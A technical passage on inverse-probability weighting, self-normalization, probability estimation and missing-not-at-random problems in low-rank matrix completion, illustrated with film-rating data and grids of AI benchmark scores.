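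Choi, Kwon and Liao (2023), in *Inference for Low-rank Completion without Sample Splitting*, note that weighting corrects the objective but doesn't undo the shrinkage caused by the penalty. They therefore use the weighted, penalized fit only as a starting point. They take the row numbers from it, regress the observed scores on them to get column numbers, and then regress the scores on the column numbers to get new row numbers. Neither regression uses weights or a penalty. Under their assumptions, which include an approximately correct low-rank model, the errors in the final estimates are close to normally distributed in large grids, so they can compute a confidence interval for a single filled-in cell.

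### Standard errors and effective sample size

A weighted log-likelihood is not the log-probability of the data, so the usual standard errors don't apply to it. Those come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, and a sharper peak means a smaller error. A weight of 5 sharpens the peak as much as five separate scores would, although there is only one. The sandwich formula, which Ge and colleagues credit to Shimodaira's work of 2000, allows for this:

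variance = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

Here H is the curvature of the weighted loss and G is the variance of its slope. For an unweighted likelihood with a correct model, G equals H and the formula reduces to the usual H⁻¹. With weights, H contains each weight and G contains its square, so the two no longer cancel.

Suppose the 200 models all had the same true mean, and each score had noise with a standard deviation of 16, or a variance of 256. The 80 weights of 1.25 and 20 weights of 5 add up to 200, and their squares add up to 625. The sandwich variance of the weighted mean is 256 × 625 / 200² = 4, so the standard error is 2. The curvature alone gives a variance of 256/200 and a standard error of 1.1, which is far too small.

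A plain mean of 64 such scores would also have a variance of 4, so the 100 weighted scores have an effective sample size of 64. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits Kish with the general formula, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. When the weights are known inverse probabilities, this is roughly the number of cells in the target divided by the average of 1/π, here 200 / 3.125 = 64. The error rate that *Statistical Inference for Matching Decisions via Matrix Completion under Dependent Missingness* derives for individual cells of a weighted low-rank fit depends on the same average.

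Effective sample size is only a rough guide. *balance* (2023), a paper on a survey-weighting package, notes that Kish's formula assumes weights unrelated to the outcome. That assumption fails in the benchmark example, where the large weights all belong to weak models. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also warns that ignoring the quantity being averaged can introduce substantial error.

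### Self-normalization and clipping

If every strong model in the earlier example scores 80 and every weak one scores 40, each observed weak score more or fewer than the expected 20 moves the Horvitz–Thompson mean by one point, and each observed strong score more or fewer than the expected 80 moves it by half a point. If the cells are observed independently, the mean has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Much of this variation does not come from differences between models. Even if all 200 models scored 60, the standard deviation would be 6.2 points, because the total weight of the observed cells varies around 200.

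Self-normalization removes that variation by dividing by the total weight of the observed cells instead of by N. If all models scored 60, the result would always be exactly 60. Statisticians call this the Hájek estimator, and *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) notes that it equals the coefficient from a weighted least-squares fit. It is thus the simplest weighted likelihood estimate, with a single mean for all cells. Because it is a ratio, it has a small bias, about 0.2 points here. It usually varies less than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, though *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) cautions that this isn't always so. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) attributes the lower variance partly to the positive correlation between the ratio's numerator and denominator.

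For a given mask, self-normalization divides the whole loss by a constant. Ma and Chen note that tuning the penalty absorbs this constant, so self-normalization makes no difference to a low-rank fit. It does matter when an analyst reports an average score or a prediction error.

Clipping limits the weights. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, which raises every probability below a threshold τ to τ. Setting τ = 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting τ = 1 makes them all equal. In the example, τ = 0.4 cuts the weight of each weak score from 5 to 2.5. The last column of the table combines bias and random variation.

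| Estimate of the true mean, 60 | Average | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 72 | 1.3 | 12.1 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 60 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Self-normalized | 60 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Self-normalized, clipped at 0.4 | 67 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The plain mean varies the least of the four but is the worst. Unequal sampling still increases the standard deviation of the mean, which would be 1.4 instead of 2.1 if every model had a 0.5 chance of being observed, which gives the same expected number of scores.

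Clipping does badly here because weak models make up half of the target. It works better when only a few cells are very unlikely to be observed. For example, the target might include one more model that scores 40 and has π = 0.001. If its score is observed, its weight of 1,000 lowers a self-normalized mean from 60 to 43. Clipping with τ = 0.05 reduces the weight to 20, and the mean falls only to 58. Clipping this weight introduces a bias of about 0.1 points, since the model is one of 201 in the target.

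Schnabel and colleagues give a bound that shows how sensitive the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is to small probabilities. If cells are observed independently, then with probability at least 1 − η the error is no more than

(1/N) × √( ½ log(2/η) × sum of (loss / π)² )

The sum runs over all cells except those that are certain to be observed. With scores in place of losses and η = 0.05, the bound for the original 200 models is 15 points, compared with 12 if every π were 0.5. This bound is cautious, since the actual error would stay below about 9 points 95% of the time. Adding the model with π = 0.001 raises the bound to 271 points, which is useless on a 100-point scale. Schnabel and colleagues conclude from a related bound that overestimating small probabilities can be worthwhile if it reduces variability more than it increases bias.

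### A film-rating test with known probabilities

Schnabel and colleagues needed a complete grid to test these estimators, so they filled in the missing ratings in the MovieLens data set of 100,000 film ratings by matrix factorization and adjusted the results to a realistic spread of one to five stars. They then drew masks that revealed 5% of the cells on average. Four- and five-star ratings were equally likely to be revealed, three-star ratings were a quarter as likely, two-star ratings a sixteenth and one-star ratings a sixty-fourth.

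The chance of observing a rating thus depended on the rating itself, so the ratings were missing not at random (MNAR) in the strict sense. Weighting could still work because the experimenters had set the probabilities. They compared five sets of predictions over 50 masks. The table gives the mean absolute error in stars, with standard deviations across masks.

| Predictions | True error | Unweighted | Weighted | Self-normalized |
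|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-star ratings changed to five | 0.102 | 0.011 ± 0.001 | 0.102 ± 0.007 | 0.102 ± 0.007 |
| Equally many four-star ratings changed to five | 0.026 | 0.173 ± 0.001 | 0.026 ± 0.000 | 0.026 ± 0.000 |
| All ratings one star lower, with ones changed to five | 2.579 | 1.168 ± 0.003 | 2.581 ± 0.031 | 2.579 ± 0.012 |
| Random errors, larger for low ratings | 1.306 | 0.912 ± 0.002 | 1.304 ± 0.012 | 1.304 ± 0.009 |
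| Three stars for ratings up to three, four for the rest | 1.320 | 0.387 ± 0.002 | 1.314 ± 0.015 | 1.318 ± 0.005 |

The unweighted averages reverse the order of the first two sets. They also make the last set look much better than the fourth, when it is actually slightly worse, because the last set's large errors fall on one-star ratings, which the masks seldom reveal. Over 50 masks, the weighted averages put the fourth and last sets in the right order. But the true difference of 0.014 is about as large as the random variation in each estimate, so even correct weights could give the wrong order with a single mask.

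Self-normalization reduced the variation by more than half for the third and last sets of predictions. It did not help with a measure of the quality of a list of 50 recommended films. For the second set, that measure's standard deviation rose from 0.41 to 0.58. When Schnabel and colleagues gave every rating the same chance of appearing, the self-normalized estimate equaled the plain average, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate did slightly worse than both.

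They also fitted low-rank models with 20 hidden numbers per row to the revealed ratings. The weighted fit predicted the full grid better than the unweighted one at every level of selection they tried. This is consistent with unweighted fits succeeding under MAR, because the film test doesn't meet the conditions they need. A low-rank model can only approximate whole-star ratings, and the mask depends on the exact rating, including the part the model misses.

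### When weights help a low-rank fit

Ge and colleagues proved a strong version of the rule that weights reduce precision when the model is right. If a correct model has a fixed number of parameters, no method can beat plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even if the target has a different mix of inputs from the data. When the model is wrong, plain maximum likelihood can settle on the wrong answer however much data there is, but they showed that the weighted version finds the best available approximation if the weights have an upper limit. Grids don't have a fixed number of parameters, because each new row adds hidden numbers, but simulations of low-rank fits show a similar pattern.

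Xiong and Pelger simulated 250-by-250 grids in which each score was an exponential function of a single product of hidden numbers, plus noise. No ordinary low-rank model fits such scores exactly, but adding hidden numbers improves the approximation. Rows with negative hidden numbers were more likely to lose their later entries. The errors below are for missing cells, as a share of the squared true values.

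| Hidden numbers per row in the fit | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.163 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.389 |
| 5 | 0.339 | 0.428 |

Weighting helped when the model was too simple, made almost no difference with three hidden numbers, and made the results worse with more than three. Adding a second and third hidden number reduced the error much more than weighting did. If one capability number leaves patterned errors in a benchmark grid, adding a second is probably worth trying before weighting. Weighting becomes more attractive if the grid is too sparse to support the larger model.

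In another of their simulations, half of the rows depended on one hidden number and half on another, and the two halves had different amounts of missing data. When the fit allowed only one hidden number, weighting reduced the error on missing cells from 0.478 to 0.288. With the correct two, the error was 0.044 without weights and 0.045 with them. Because a single hidden number can't describe both halves, weighting the first fit improved predictions for one half but worsened them for the other. The error fell from 0.721 to 0.308 in the half with more missing data and rose from 0.046 to 0.261 in the half with less. On a leaderboard, that could mean better average accuracy but worse estimates for the models that developers test most.

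Unequal sampling can also matter when the low-rank model is right. In *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that the error bound for their unweighted fit grows with the ratio of the largest observation probability to the smallest. In theory, inverse-probability weighting with the true probabilities removes this dependence. In simulations with 15% or 35% of cells observed, they compared a fit weighted using estimated probabilities with softImpute, an unweighted method with a similar penalty. Weighting helped slightly when data were plentiful and didn't help otherwise.

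On the real MovieLens ratings, the weighted fit of Chen and colleagues did worse than softImpute. This result seems to conflict with those of Schnabel and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. Chen and colleagues scored the methods on held-out ratings that users had chosen to give, so their test cells had the same selection bias as the training data. An unweighted fit is tuned to such cells, whereas a weighted fit gives up some accuracy on them to improve accuracy on the rest of the grid. Only a test on randomly chosen cells, such as ratings of the songs that Marlin and colleagues assigned to listeners, can show whether weighting achieves that improvement.

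## Estimating the probability that a cell is observed

An evaluator who picks cells at random, with set probabilities, knows each cell's probability of being observed, but anyone who compiles a grid from published results has to estimate it. The mask holds only a single one or zero for each cell, which is little evidence of that cell's probability. Methods that estimate the probabilities therefore have to assume that similar cells have similar probabilities. Naive Bayes compares cells by score, logistic regression by recorded traits of the row and column, and Ma and Chen's method by latent values inferred from the mask. Balancing methods compute weights without estimating the probabilities.

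### What wrong probabilities do

Write π̂ for the estimate of a cell's true observation probability π. The cell appears with probability π and then counts 1/π̂ times, so on average it counts π/π̂ times instead of once. The weighted loss therefore has

bias = (1/N) × sum over all cells of loss × (π/π̂ − 1)

Schnabel and colleagues subtract the average estimate from the truth, so their formula, loss × (1 − π/π̂), has the opposite sign. Both versions assume π̂ is fixed before the mask is drawn, so they are approximate when the analyst estimates π̂ from the same mask.

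The formula also works for average scores. In the earlier example, 100 strong models average 80 points and have an observation probability of 0.8, while 100 weak ones average 40 points and have an observation probability of 0.2. Suppose the analyst has the right probability for the strong models but not for the weak ones.

| Estimated probability for weak models | Horvitz–Thompson mean | Self-normalized mean |
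|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 53 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 60 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 67 |

For the Horvitz–Thompson mean, halving a probability causes twice as much bias as doubling it. Using the overall rate of 0.5 for every model gives a bias of +12, the same as the plain mean. Schnabel and colleagues point out that imperfect probability estimates are still useful if they are better than this uniform guess.

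Estimated probabilities can work better than the true ones. If the analyst estimates each group's probability as the share of the group that has scores, the weights in each group add up to exactly 100. When all strong models score 80 and all weak ones score 40, the weighted mean is then exactly 60 for any mask with at least one score from each group. With the true probabilities, the weighted mean has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. In Schnabel and colleagues' film test, estimated probabilities also sometimes gave a more accurate estimate of squared error than the known ones.

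### Naive Bayes on the score

Schnabel and colleagues' first method uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely a cell is to be observed if it has a given score:

π̂ = (share of observed scores with that value) × (share of cells observed) / (share of all cells with that value)

The fraction of cells that are filled and the distribution of observed scores can be calculated from the grid. Estimating the distribution of scores across all cells requires a small random sample of cells, because the observed scores may not be typical. Suppose a grid is 20% full and 60% of its observed scores are above 50, but only 30% of the scores in a random sample of cells are above 50. The estimated probability that a cell is observed is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.40 for scores above 50 and 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.11 for the rest, so the weights are 2.5 and 8.75.

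Of the four methods, only naive Bayes lets the probability depend on the cell's own score. It can therefore correct for scores that are missing not at random (MNAR) in the strict sense, if every score value has some chance of being observed. But it gives all cells with the same score the same probability, whatever their row or column.

A small random sample also makes the weights noisy, since each weight is proportional to a share estimated from that sample. If 10% of all cells have a certain value, the share estimated from 50 random cells has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the weight for that value will typically be off by about 40%. Schnabel and colleagues shrank the random sample in their film simulation and found that weighting never did worse than leaving the ratings unweighted, even with poor estimates. But their simulated mask depended only on the star rating,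 as naive Bayes assumes, so the test measured the effect of sampling error but not of a wrong model.

### Logistic regression on row and column traits

Their second method needs no random sample. It treats every cell of the mask as a data point and predicts whether the cell holds a score:

x = (sum of coefficient × trait) + row offset + column offset

The logistic curve then converts x into π̂.

For a benchmark grid, the traits might include the developer's size, the model's release date and the cost of the test. Suppose the fitted x is −2, plus 1.5 if the developer is a large laboratory and plus 1 if the benchmark was less than a year old when the model came out. A large laboratory's score on a recent benchmark then has an estimated probability of 62% of being observed and a weight of 1.6. A small developer's score on an old benchmark has an estimated probability of 12% and a weight of 8.4.

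The method assumes that, among cells with the same traits and offsets, the score is unrelated to whether the cell is observed. If laboratories withhold poor results, two cells with the same traits can have very different true probabilities of being observed, but the regression gives them the same weight. An unrecorded trait that affects both scores and reporting causes the same problem, as in Li's example of users' salaries.

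### A low-rank fit to the mask

Ma and Chen replace the recorded traits with hidden numbers. They noticed that real masks have a block structure. In the MovieLens data, for example, one group of users tended to rate action, adventure and war films but not documentaries. A benchmark grid could have similar blocks if some developers report mostly coding tests and others mostly image tests.

The method gives each cell a number a, which the logistic curve converts to the probability that the cell is observed. It chooses the a values that maximize the log-likelihood given earlier for right and wrong answers, with the mask's ones and zeros in place of the answers. The nuclear norm of the table of a values can be at most τ times the square root of the number of cells, and no a value can exceed γ in absolute value. Ma and Chen solve this convex problem with an algorithm that Davenport and colleagues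 designed for completing tables of ones and zeros. The mask has no missing entries, so here the algorithm only smooths it.

The limit τ has to be neither too tight nor too loose, because either extreme makes all the weights equal. The result is then the unweighted fit, apart from a change in the relative strength of the penalty. At τ = 0, every probability is 0.5. With no limits, the fit reproduces the mask, so every observed cell gets a probability of 1.

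Ma and Chen tested the method on two simulated grids of 200 rows and 300 columns. In the first, based on the horror and romance fans described earlier, the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities was 0.052, compared with 0.035 for naive Bayes. In the second, row and column traits determined the probabilities. The error was 0.0119, compared with 0.0002 for logistic regression on all the traits, 0.0070 on row traits only and 0.0065 on column traits only. Each of the last two models leaves out roughly what the other captures, so a single constant probability would probably have had an error of about their sum, 0.0135, which is only slightly worse than the error of the mask-based estimates.

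More accurate probabilities did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. On the second grid, the squared error of probabilistic matrix factorization, a standard low-rank method, was 0.161 without weights, 0.159 with the nearly perfect logistic weights and 0.146 with the mask-based weights. Ma and Chen had drawn the ratings and the probabilities separately, so there was no selection bias that the weights could have removed to produce this improvement. On the first grid, mask-based weights cut the error of a simpler factorization from 1.359 to 0.861 but raised softImpute's from 0.374 to 0.412.

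### The error bound for a benchmark grid

Ma and Chen also prove a bound on the method's error. Let R and C be the numbers of rows and columns, ψ the largest absolute size of any score or prediction, and p the lowest observation probability that the limits allow. Suppose that cells are observed independently, that the true probabilities satisfy both limits, and that the analyst has set γ no higher than necessary. Then, with probability at least 1 − 70.3/(R + C) − δ, two statements hold:

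mean squared error of π̂ ≤ 4eτ × (1/√R + 1/√C)

|weighted loss − full-grid loss| ≤ (8ψ²√(eτ) / p²) × (R^(−1/4) + C^(−1/4)) + (4ψ² / p) × √(log(2/δ) / (2RC))

The grid that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled has 84 rows and 133 columns, so the first bound is 2.13τ. If the average observation probability equals the share of cells that are filled, 23.3%, then τ is at least 1.19, and it is that low only if every cell has the same probability. Even then, the bound is 2.5, whereas guessing 0.5 for every cell gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. A square grid would need about 10,700 rows and as many columns for the bound to fall to 0.25.

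The bound on the loss is even weaker. With the scores shifted from 0–100 to between −50 and 50, so that ψ = 50, and with p = 0.233 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 415,000 squared points, although no squared error can exceed 10,000. The theorem guarantees this bound only with a probability of 63%. Halving the main term takes sixteen times as many rows and columns, so a square grid would need about 300 million of each to bring the bound down to 10,000. If the probabilities instead ranged from 5% to 95% and the table of a values had rank three, the bound for the 84-by-133 grid could be as high as 18.6 million.

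The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful for a grid of this size, but the method may still work on one. The bound covers the worst case that the assumptions allow, and actual errors can be far smaller. For Ma and Chen's simulated grids, the first bound would be 1.4 with τ = 1, while the actual errors were 0.012 and 0.052.

A rank-three table of probabilities for the 84-by-133 grid has 651 parameters, and the mask has 11,172 entries, or about 17 per parameter. By this rough count, the mask has enough data to show broad patterns but not to estimate individual probabilities precisely. If developers report whole suites of tests together, the entries are not independent and contain less information than the same number of independent entries would. Ma and Chen list dependence between cells as an open problem, along with probabilities of exactly zero. Their example of a zero probability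 is a clinical measurement that applies only to women, so there is no meaningful value to fill in for men. Similarly, a text-only model has no meaningful score on an image test.

### Limiting very small probabilities

The loss bound contains 1/p², so it weakens quickly as the probabilities get smaller. Small probabilities are common in sparse data. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (Mao, Wong and Chen, 2018) estimated the probabilities for the Yahoo song ratings, and the largest was about 24,000 times the smallest.

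Mao and colleagues also fit a low-rank logistic model to the mask, with two changes. A nuclear-norm penalty pulls every a value toward zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. That is much too high for the Yahoo grid, where only 2.4% of the cells are filled. So they split each a value into a mean for the whole grid and a deviation from it, and penalize only the deviations. They then re-estimate the deviations with a tighter limit β on their size. If the mean is −1.19, β = 1.5 keeps all probabilities between 6% and 58%, so no weight exceeds 16. Setting β to zero makes all the weights equal.

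Clipping would also cap the weights, but it changes only the extreme probabilities. Mao and colleagues argue that allowing extreme values in the first fit makes the other estimates less accurate too, so they refit the whole table. On the Yahoo data, the new limit made almost no difference. The root-mean-square error on randomly assigned songs was 1.0383 without the limit, 1.0381 when it affected 5% of the cells, and 1.0490 when it affected 10%. Leaving the mean unpenalized mattered more, since the error was 1.1065 with the kind of fit that Ma and Chen use.

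Chen and colleagues avoid weights because, when few cells are observed, weighted estimates vary widely and are sensitive to errors in the probability model. They fit the scores and the mask together, using two low-rank models that can share some of their hidden numbers. The objective adds the squared error on observed scores to the negative log-likelihood of the mask, with a tuning parameter that sets their relative importance. The pattern of gaps can then help estimate a row's hidden numbers directly.

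### Balancing weights

Wang, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Matrix Completion with Model-free Weighting*, keep the weights but drop the probability model. They start from what the weights are for, which is to make the weighted loss match the full-grid loss. Make a table with the weight minus 1 in each observed cell and −1 in each empty cell. If the scores have no noise,

weighted loss − full-grid loss = (1/N) × sum over all cells of table entry × squared error

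Nobody knows the errors in advance, so the weights should keep this sum small for every plausible low-rank pattern of errors. Wang and colleagues show that the table's largest singular value limits how far the sum can be from zero, and they choose the weights that minimize that value. Each weight must be at least 1, as any inverse probability is, and a limit on the sum of squared weights keeps them from becoming extreme.

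Suppose ten models and ten benchmarks form a block of 100 cells, only 20 of which have scores. If every weight is 1, the 20 observed cells contribute 0 to the block's total and the 80 empty ones contribute −80. Raising the weights to 5 makes the observed cells contribute 20 × 4 = 80, which brings the total to zero. The method balances all such patterns in the grid at once, including overlapping ones. It cannot balance an empty block, which has no scores to weight.

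The calculation uses only the mask, so the weights can't be used to detect that a developer withheld a result because it was low. The theory assumes that cells are observed independently, with probabilities above zero, and that the mask is unrelated to the noise in the scores. Under these conditions, the error bound grows with one over the square root of the smallest observation probability. This factor is about 10 if probabilities range from 1% to nearly 100%, compared with about 100 in the earlier bound for estimates that don't use the true probabilities. Researchers had previously proved the square-root rate only for weights based on the true probabilities.

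Wang and colleagues simulated 200-by-200 grids of rank five, with a quarter of the cells observed on average. They compared their method against the same estimator with all weights set to 1. The figures are root-mean-square errors over the whole grid.

| Which cells were more likely to be observed | Equal weights | Balancing weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.682 | 0.679 |
| Those with high values | 0.628 | 0.624 |
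| Those with low values | 1.026 | 0.925 |

Published benchmark results probably most resemble the second row, where the weights reduced the error by less than 1%. This small gain is consistent with the theory of unweighted fits, since the low-rank model was correct and the mask depended only on the expected values.

### Tests on randomly assigned ratings

Two real data sets have test ratings for randomly chosen items, so researchers can use them to check whether estimated weights improve predictions for typical cells. One is the Yahoo song data that Marlin and colleagues collected. The other is Coat, which Schnabel and colleagues created by asking 290 people to shop for a coat in a simulated online store with 300 coats. Each person then rated 24 coats they chose and 16 random ones.

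Schnabel and colleagues trained on the self-selected ratings and tested on the random ones. Weighting reduced the squared error of matrix factorization from 1.891 to 0.989 on Yahoo and from 1.202 to 1.093 on Coat. For Yahoo, they computed the weights with naive Bayes, setting aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how common each rating is. For Coat, they used logistic regression on traits such as the shopper's age group and the coat's color, with no random ratings. The improvement was much larger on Yahoo, where they used a random sample to compute the weights. Someone compiling published benchmark scores usually lacks such a sample.

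Ma and Chen's results on Coat are less encouraging. The table gives squared errors on the random ratings.

| Algorithm | No weights | Mask-based weights | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic matrix factorization | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.025 | 1.034 |
| SVD | 1.203 | 1.202 | 1.234 | 1.246 |
| SVD++ | 1.208 | 1.248 | 1.418 | 1.488 |
| softImpute | 1.064 | 0.998 | 1.069 | 1.052 |
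| Max-norm | 1.168 | 1.471 | 1.537 | 1.460 |
| Weighted trace norm | 1.396 | 1.396 | 1.340 | 1.329 |

Logistic weights made five of the six algorithms worse. Mask-based weights clearly helped only softImpute and clearly hurt the max-norm method. Unweighted probabilistic matrix factorization did better than the weighted fit of Schnabel and colleagues, so the choice of algorithm and its tuning mattered more than the weights.

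On MovieLens, Ma and Chen's mask-based weights lowered SVD's error from 0.862 to 0.821, the lowest of any method they tried. But the test ratings covered only films that users had chosen to rate, as in the MovieLens test by Chen and colleagues.

Tuning may also explain part of the large Yahoo improvement. The next table compares mean squared errors from three papers, with root-mean-square errors squared to match. The test sets differ slightly, and the unweighted figure for Mao and colleagues comes from softImpute, not their own algorithm.

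| Work | Use of random ratings before the test | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabel and colleagues | 5%, to estimate the weights | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Mao and colleagues | None | 1.910 | 1.078 |
| Wang and colleagues | Half, to tune every method | 1.069 | 1.022 |

When Wang and colleagues tuned both versions of their estimator on random ratings, balancing weights reduced the squared error by only 4% on Yahoo and 2% on Coat. In their tests, softImpute had a squared error of 1.48 on Yahoo, compared with 1.91 when Mao and colleagues tuned it on ratings that users had chosen to give. An unweighted fit may therefore do badly partly because the analyst tunes its penalty on unrepresentative cells. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that estimated weights can make up for much of this without a random sample, at least with about 300,000 ratings to learn from, but the 84-by-133 benchmark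 grid has only about 2,600 scores.

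## Why weights fail when the unseen score decides whether it is reported

In the earlier example of 100 strong and 100 weak AI models, strong models had an 80% chance of having a score and weak ones had a 20% chance. Weights of 1.25 and 5 recovered the true mean of 60 because, within each group, a model's own score did not affect whether it appeared. Now suppose developers look at each result before deciding whether to report it, and report high scores more often. Nothing else in the grid predicts which of the two possible scores a model gets.

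| Group | Score | Models | Chance of a report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Strong | 70 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Weak | 50 | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Weak | 30 | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |

The true mean is still 60, and the groups still have overall reporting rates of 80% and 20%. With the expected numbers of reports, the plain mean is 75. Weights of 1.25 and 5 make each group count as 100 models, but the reported strong scores average 82.5 instead of 80, and the reported weak scores average 45 instead of 40. The weighted mean is therefore 63.75, because the weights correct the excess of strong models but not the excess of good results within each group.

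Weights based on each score's own probability of being reported correct both. The 30 reported 70s count as 30/0.6 = 50, the five reported 30s count as 5/0.1 = 50, and so on, which gives a mean of 60. To compute these weights, the analyst has to know how much less often developers report a 70 than a 90.

### Probabilities that the data cannot reveal

Of the 100 strong models, 50 have a reported score of 90, 30 have a reported score of 70, and 20 have no reported score. All 20 missing scores are 70s, but the reported data would look exactly the same if the missing scores had the same mix of 90s and 70s as the reported ones.

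| Explanation | Missing strong scores | Missing weak scores | Chance of reporting a 90, 70, 50, 30 | Mean of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 20 at 70 | 35 at 50, 45 at 30 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60 |
| Same mix as the reported scores | 12.5 at 90, 7.5 at 70 | 60 at 50, 20 at 30 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 63.75 |

A larger grid wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same share of each reported score at any size. Statisticians say the reporting probabilities are not identified. Methods that estimate these probabilities from the mask and recorded traits, including Ma and Chen's, can at best find 0.8 and 0.2 here.

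The problem is general, as Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. Their proof starts from any fitted model in which scores are missing not at random (MNAR) and splits it into three parts:

- how often each pattern of gaps occurs
- how the observed scores are distributed within each pattern
- how the missing scores are distributed, given the observed scores and the pattern

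The data provide evidence only about the first two parts. If we replace the third part with the distribution implied by missing at random (MAR), the likelihood doesn't change, because the probabilities of the missing scores still add up to one. The new model fits the observed data equally well but generally predicts different missing scores. In the table, the second explanation is the MAR counterpart of the first.

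A significance test can still reject MAR in favor of a particular MNAR model. But Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test assumes the MNAR model is right, and the analyst can check that model only against the observed data.

The analyst needs information or assumptions beyond the observed data. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Rotnitzky and Robins that the data cannot determine both the missingness probabilities and the outcome distribution if both are completely unknown. According to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), two common remedies are to assume a formula for the selection process or to find an auxiliary variable that has no direct role in part of the model. A small random sample of cells would also work, since naive Bayes could use it to estimate how common each score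 is in the whole grid.

In a grid, whether a developer reports a coding score may depend on the model's mathematics score, which may also be missing. The analyst can then study the reporting decision only among models with a reported mathematics score, and those models are a selected group too. *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (2026) explains that whether they can stand in for all models depends on the assumed missingness process.

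### Scores with no chance of appearing

Suppose instead that developers report every 90 and every 50 but never a 70 or a 30. Half the scores in each group are then reported, so the plain mean and the group-weighted mean are both 70. Even an analyst who knew the reporting rule exactly could not correct the mean, because the data contain no 70s or 30s to weight more heavily. Counting each 50 three times as much as each 90 would happen to give 60, but the analyst could not derive that ratio from the data or the reporting rule.

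This is a failure of positivity, the condition that every cell in the target average has some chance of being observed. Reporting can depend on scores without violating positivity. In one simulation by Agarwal and colleagues, users are more likely to rate films they strongly like or dislike than films they feel neutral about, but every film has some chance of being rated. The rule of publishing only scores above 50 violates positivity.

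A low-rank fit can sometimes fill cells that had no chance of being reported, as it did for model D's science score. That worked because the laboratory's rule depended on mathematics scores, and D's other scores determined its hidden ones. Here, nothing else in the grid distinguishes a strong model that scored 70 from one that scored 90, so a fit to the reported scores would predict 90 for both.

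### Two meanings of the true probability

Schnabel and colleagues proved that weighting by the true probabilities is unbiased even when a rating's value affects whether it appears. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that weighting fails even with "oracle" probabilities taken from the simulation that generated the data. The two results are compatible because they use different probabilities.

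Schnabel and colleagues hold the ratings fixed and ask how likely each cell is to appear, so their probability can depend on the cell's own rating. In the example, these are the probabilities 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Howe's probabilities are exact too, but they depend only on recorded variables and average over everything else that affects the outcome. In the example, they would be 0.8 and 0.2. With m again standing for a cell's entry in the mask,

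average of (m / probability given the score) × score = average of all scores in the group

average of (m / probability given the group) × score = average of reported scores in the group

For the strong models, the first average is 80 and the second is 82.5. Without outside information or assumptions, an analyst who has only the recorded variables can estimate only the second kind of probability.

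### Heckman's two-equation model

Economists have a similar problem with wages, which they observe only for people who have jobs. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the resulting bias as the effect of a variable missing from the regression, and showed how to estimate that variable. For benchmark scores, the model has one equation for reporting and one for the score:

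the developer reports the score if a + u > 0

score = f + ε

Here a is an index computed from recorded variables, and f is the expected score. The terms u and ε are normally distributed influences that nobody recorded. They have standard deviations of 1 and σ and a correlation of ρ. If ρ is positive, developers tend to report results that are better than expected. The chance of a report is Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and

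average reported score = f + ρσλ, where λ = φ(a) / Φ(a)

with φ the normal density. The quantity λ, known as the inverse Mills ratio, is larger when reports are rarer. It is 0.35 when developers report 80% of scores, 1.40 when they report 20%, and 2.06 when they report 5%. If ρ is zero, the correction term ρσλ disappears and the data are MAR.

Suppose 200 equally good models have a true average of 80, with σ = 10 and ρ = 0.5. Half appear at a conference with a generous page limit, where authors report 80% of scores. The other half appear at a conference with a strict limit, where authors report 20%. The reported scores average 80 + 5 × 0.35 = 81.75 at the first conference and 80 + 5 × 1.40 = 87 at the second.

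An analyst who sees only those two averages and the reporting rates can recover the true average. The averages differ by 5.25 and the λ values by 1.05, so ρσ is 5.25/1.05 = 5. Subtracting 5 × 0.35 from 81.75 gives 80. Heckman's two-step method extends this to many variables by fitting a regression to the mask to estimate λ for each unit, then including λ as a predictor in a regression fitted to the reported scores.

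Inverse-probability weighting makes the estimate in this example worse. It raises the mean of the reported scores from 82.8 to 84.4 because it gives more influence to the conference with the strict limit, where selection is strongest.

The page limit is a reporting instrument, a variable that changes whether a score is reported but has no effect on the score. To see why the method needs one, suppose there is no page limit to compare. Authors report 80% of strong models' scores, which average 81.75, and 20% of weak models' scores, which average 47. Then

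strong mean + 0.35 × ρσ = 81.75

weak mean + 1.40 × ρσ = 47

These are two equations with three unknowns. True means of 80 and 40 fit if ρσ = 5, and true means of 81.75 and 47 fit if ρσ = 0. The analyst can still get an answer by relying on the assumed normal distribution, since selection changes the shape of the distribution of reported scores, but the answer then depends on that assumption being correct.

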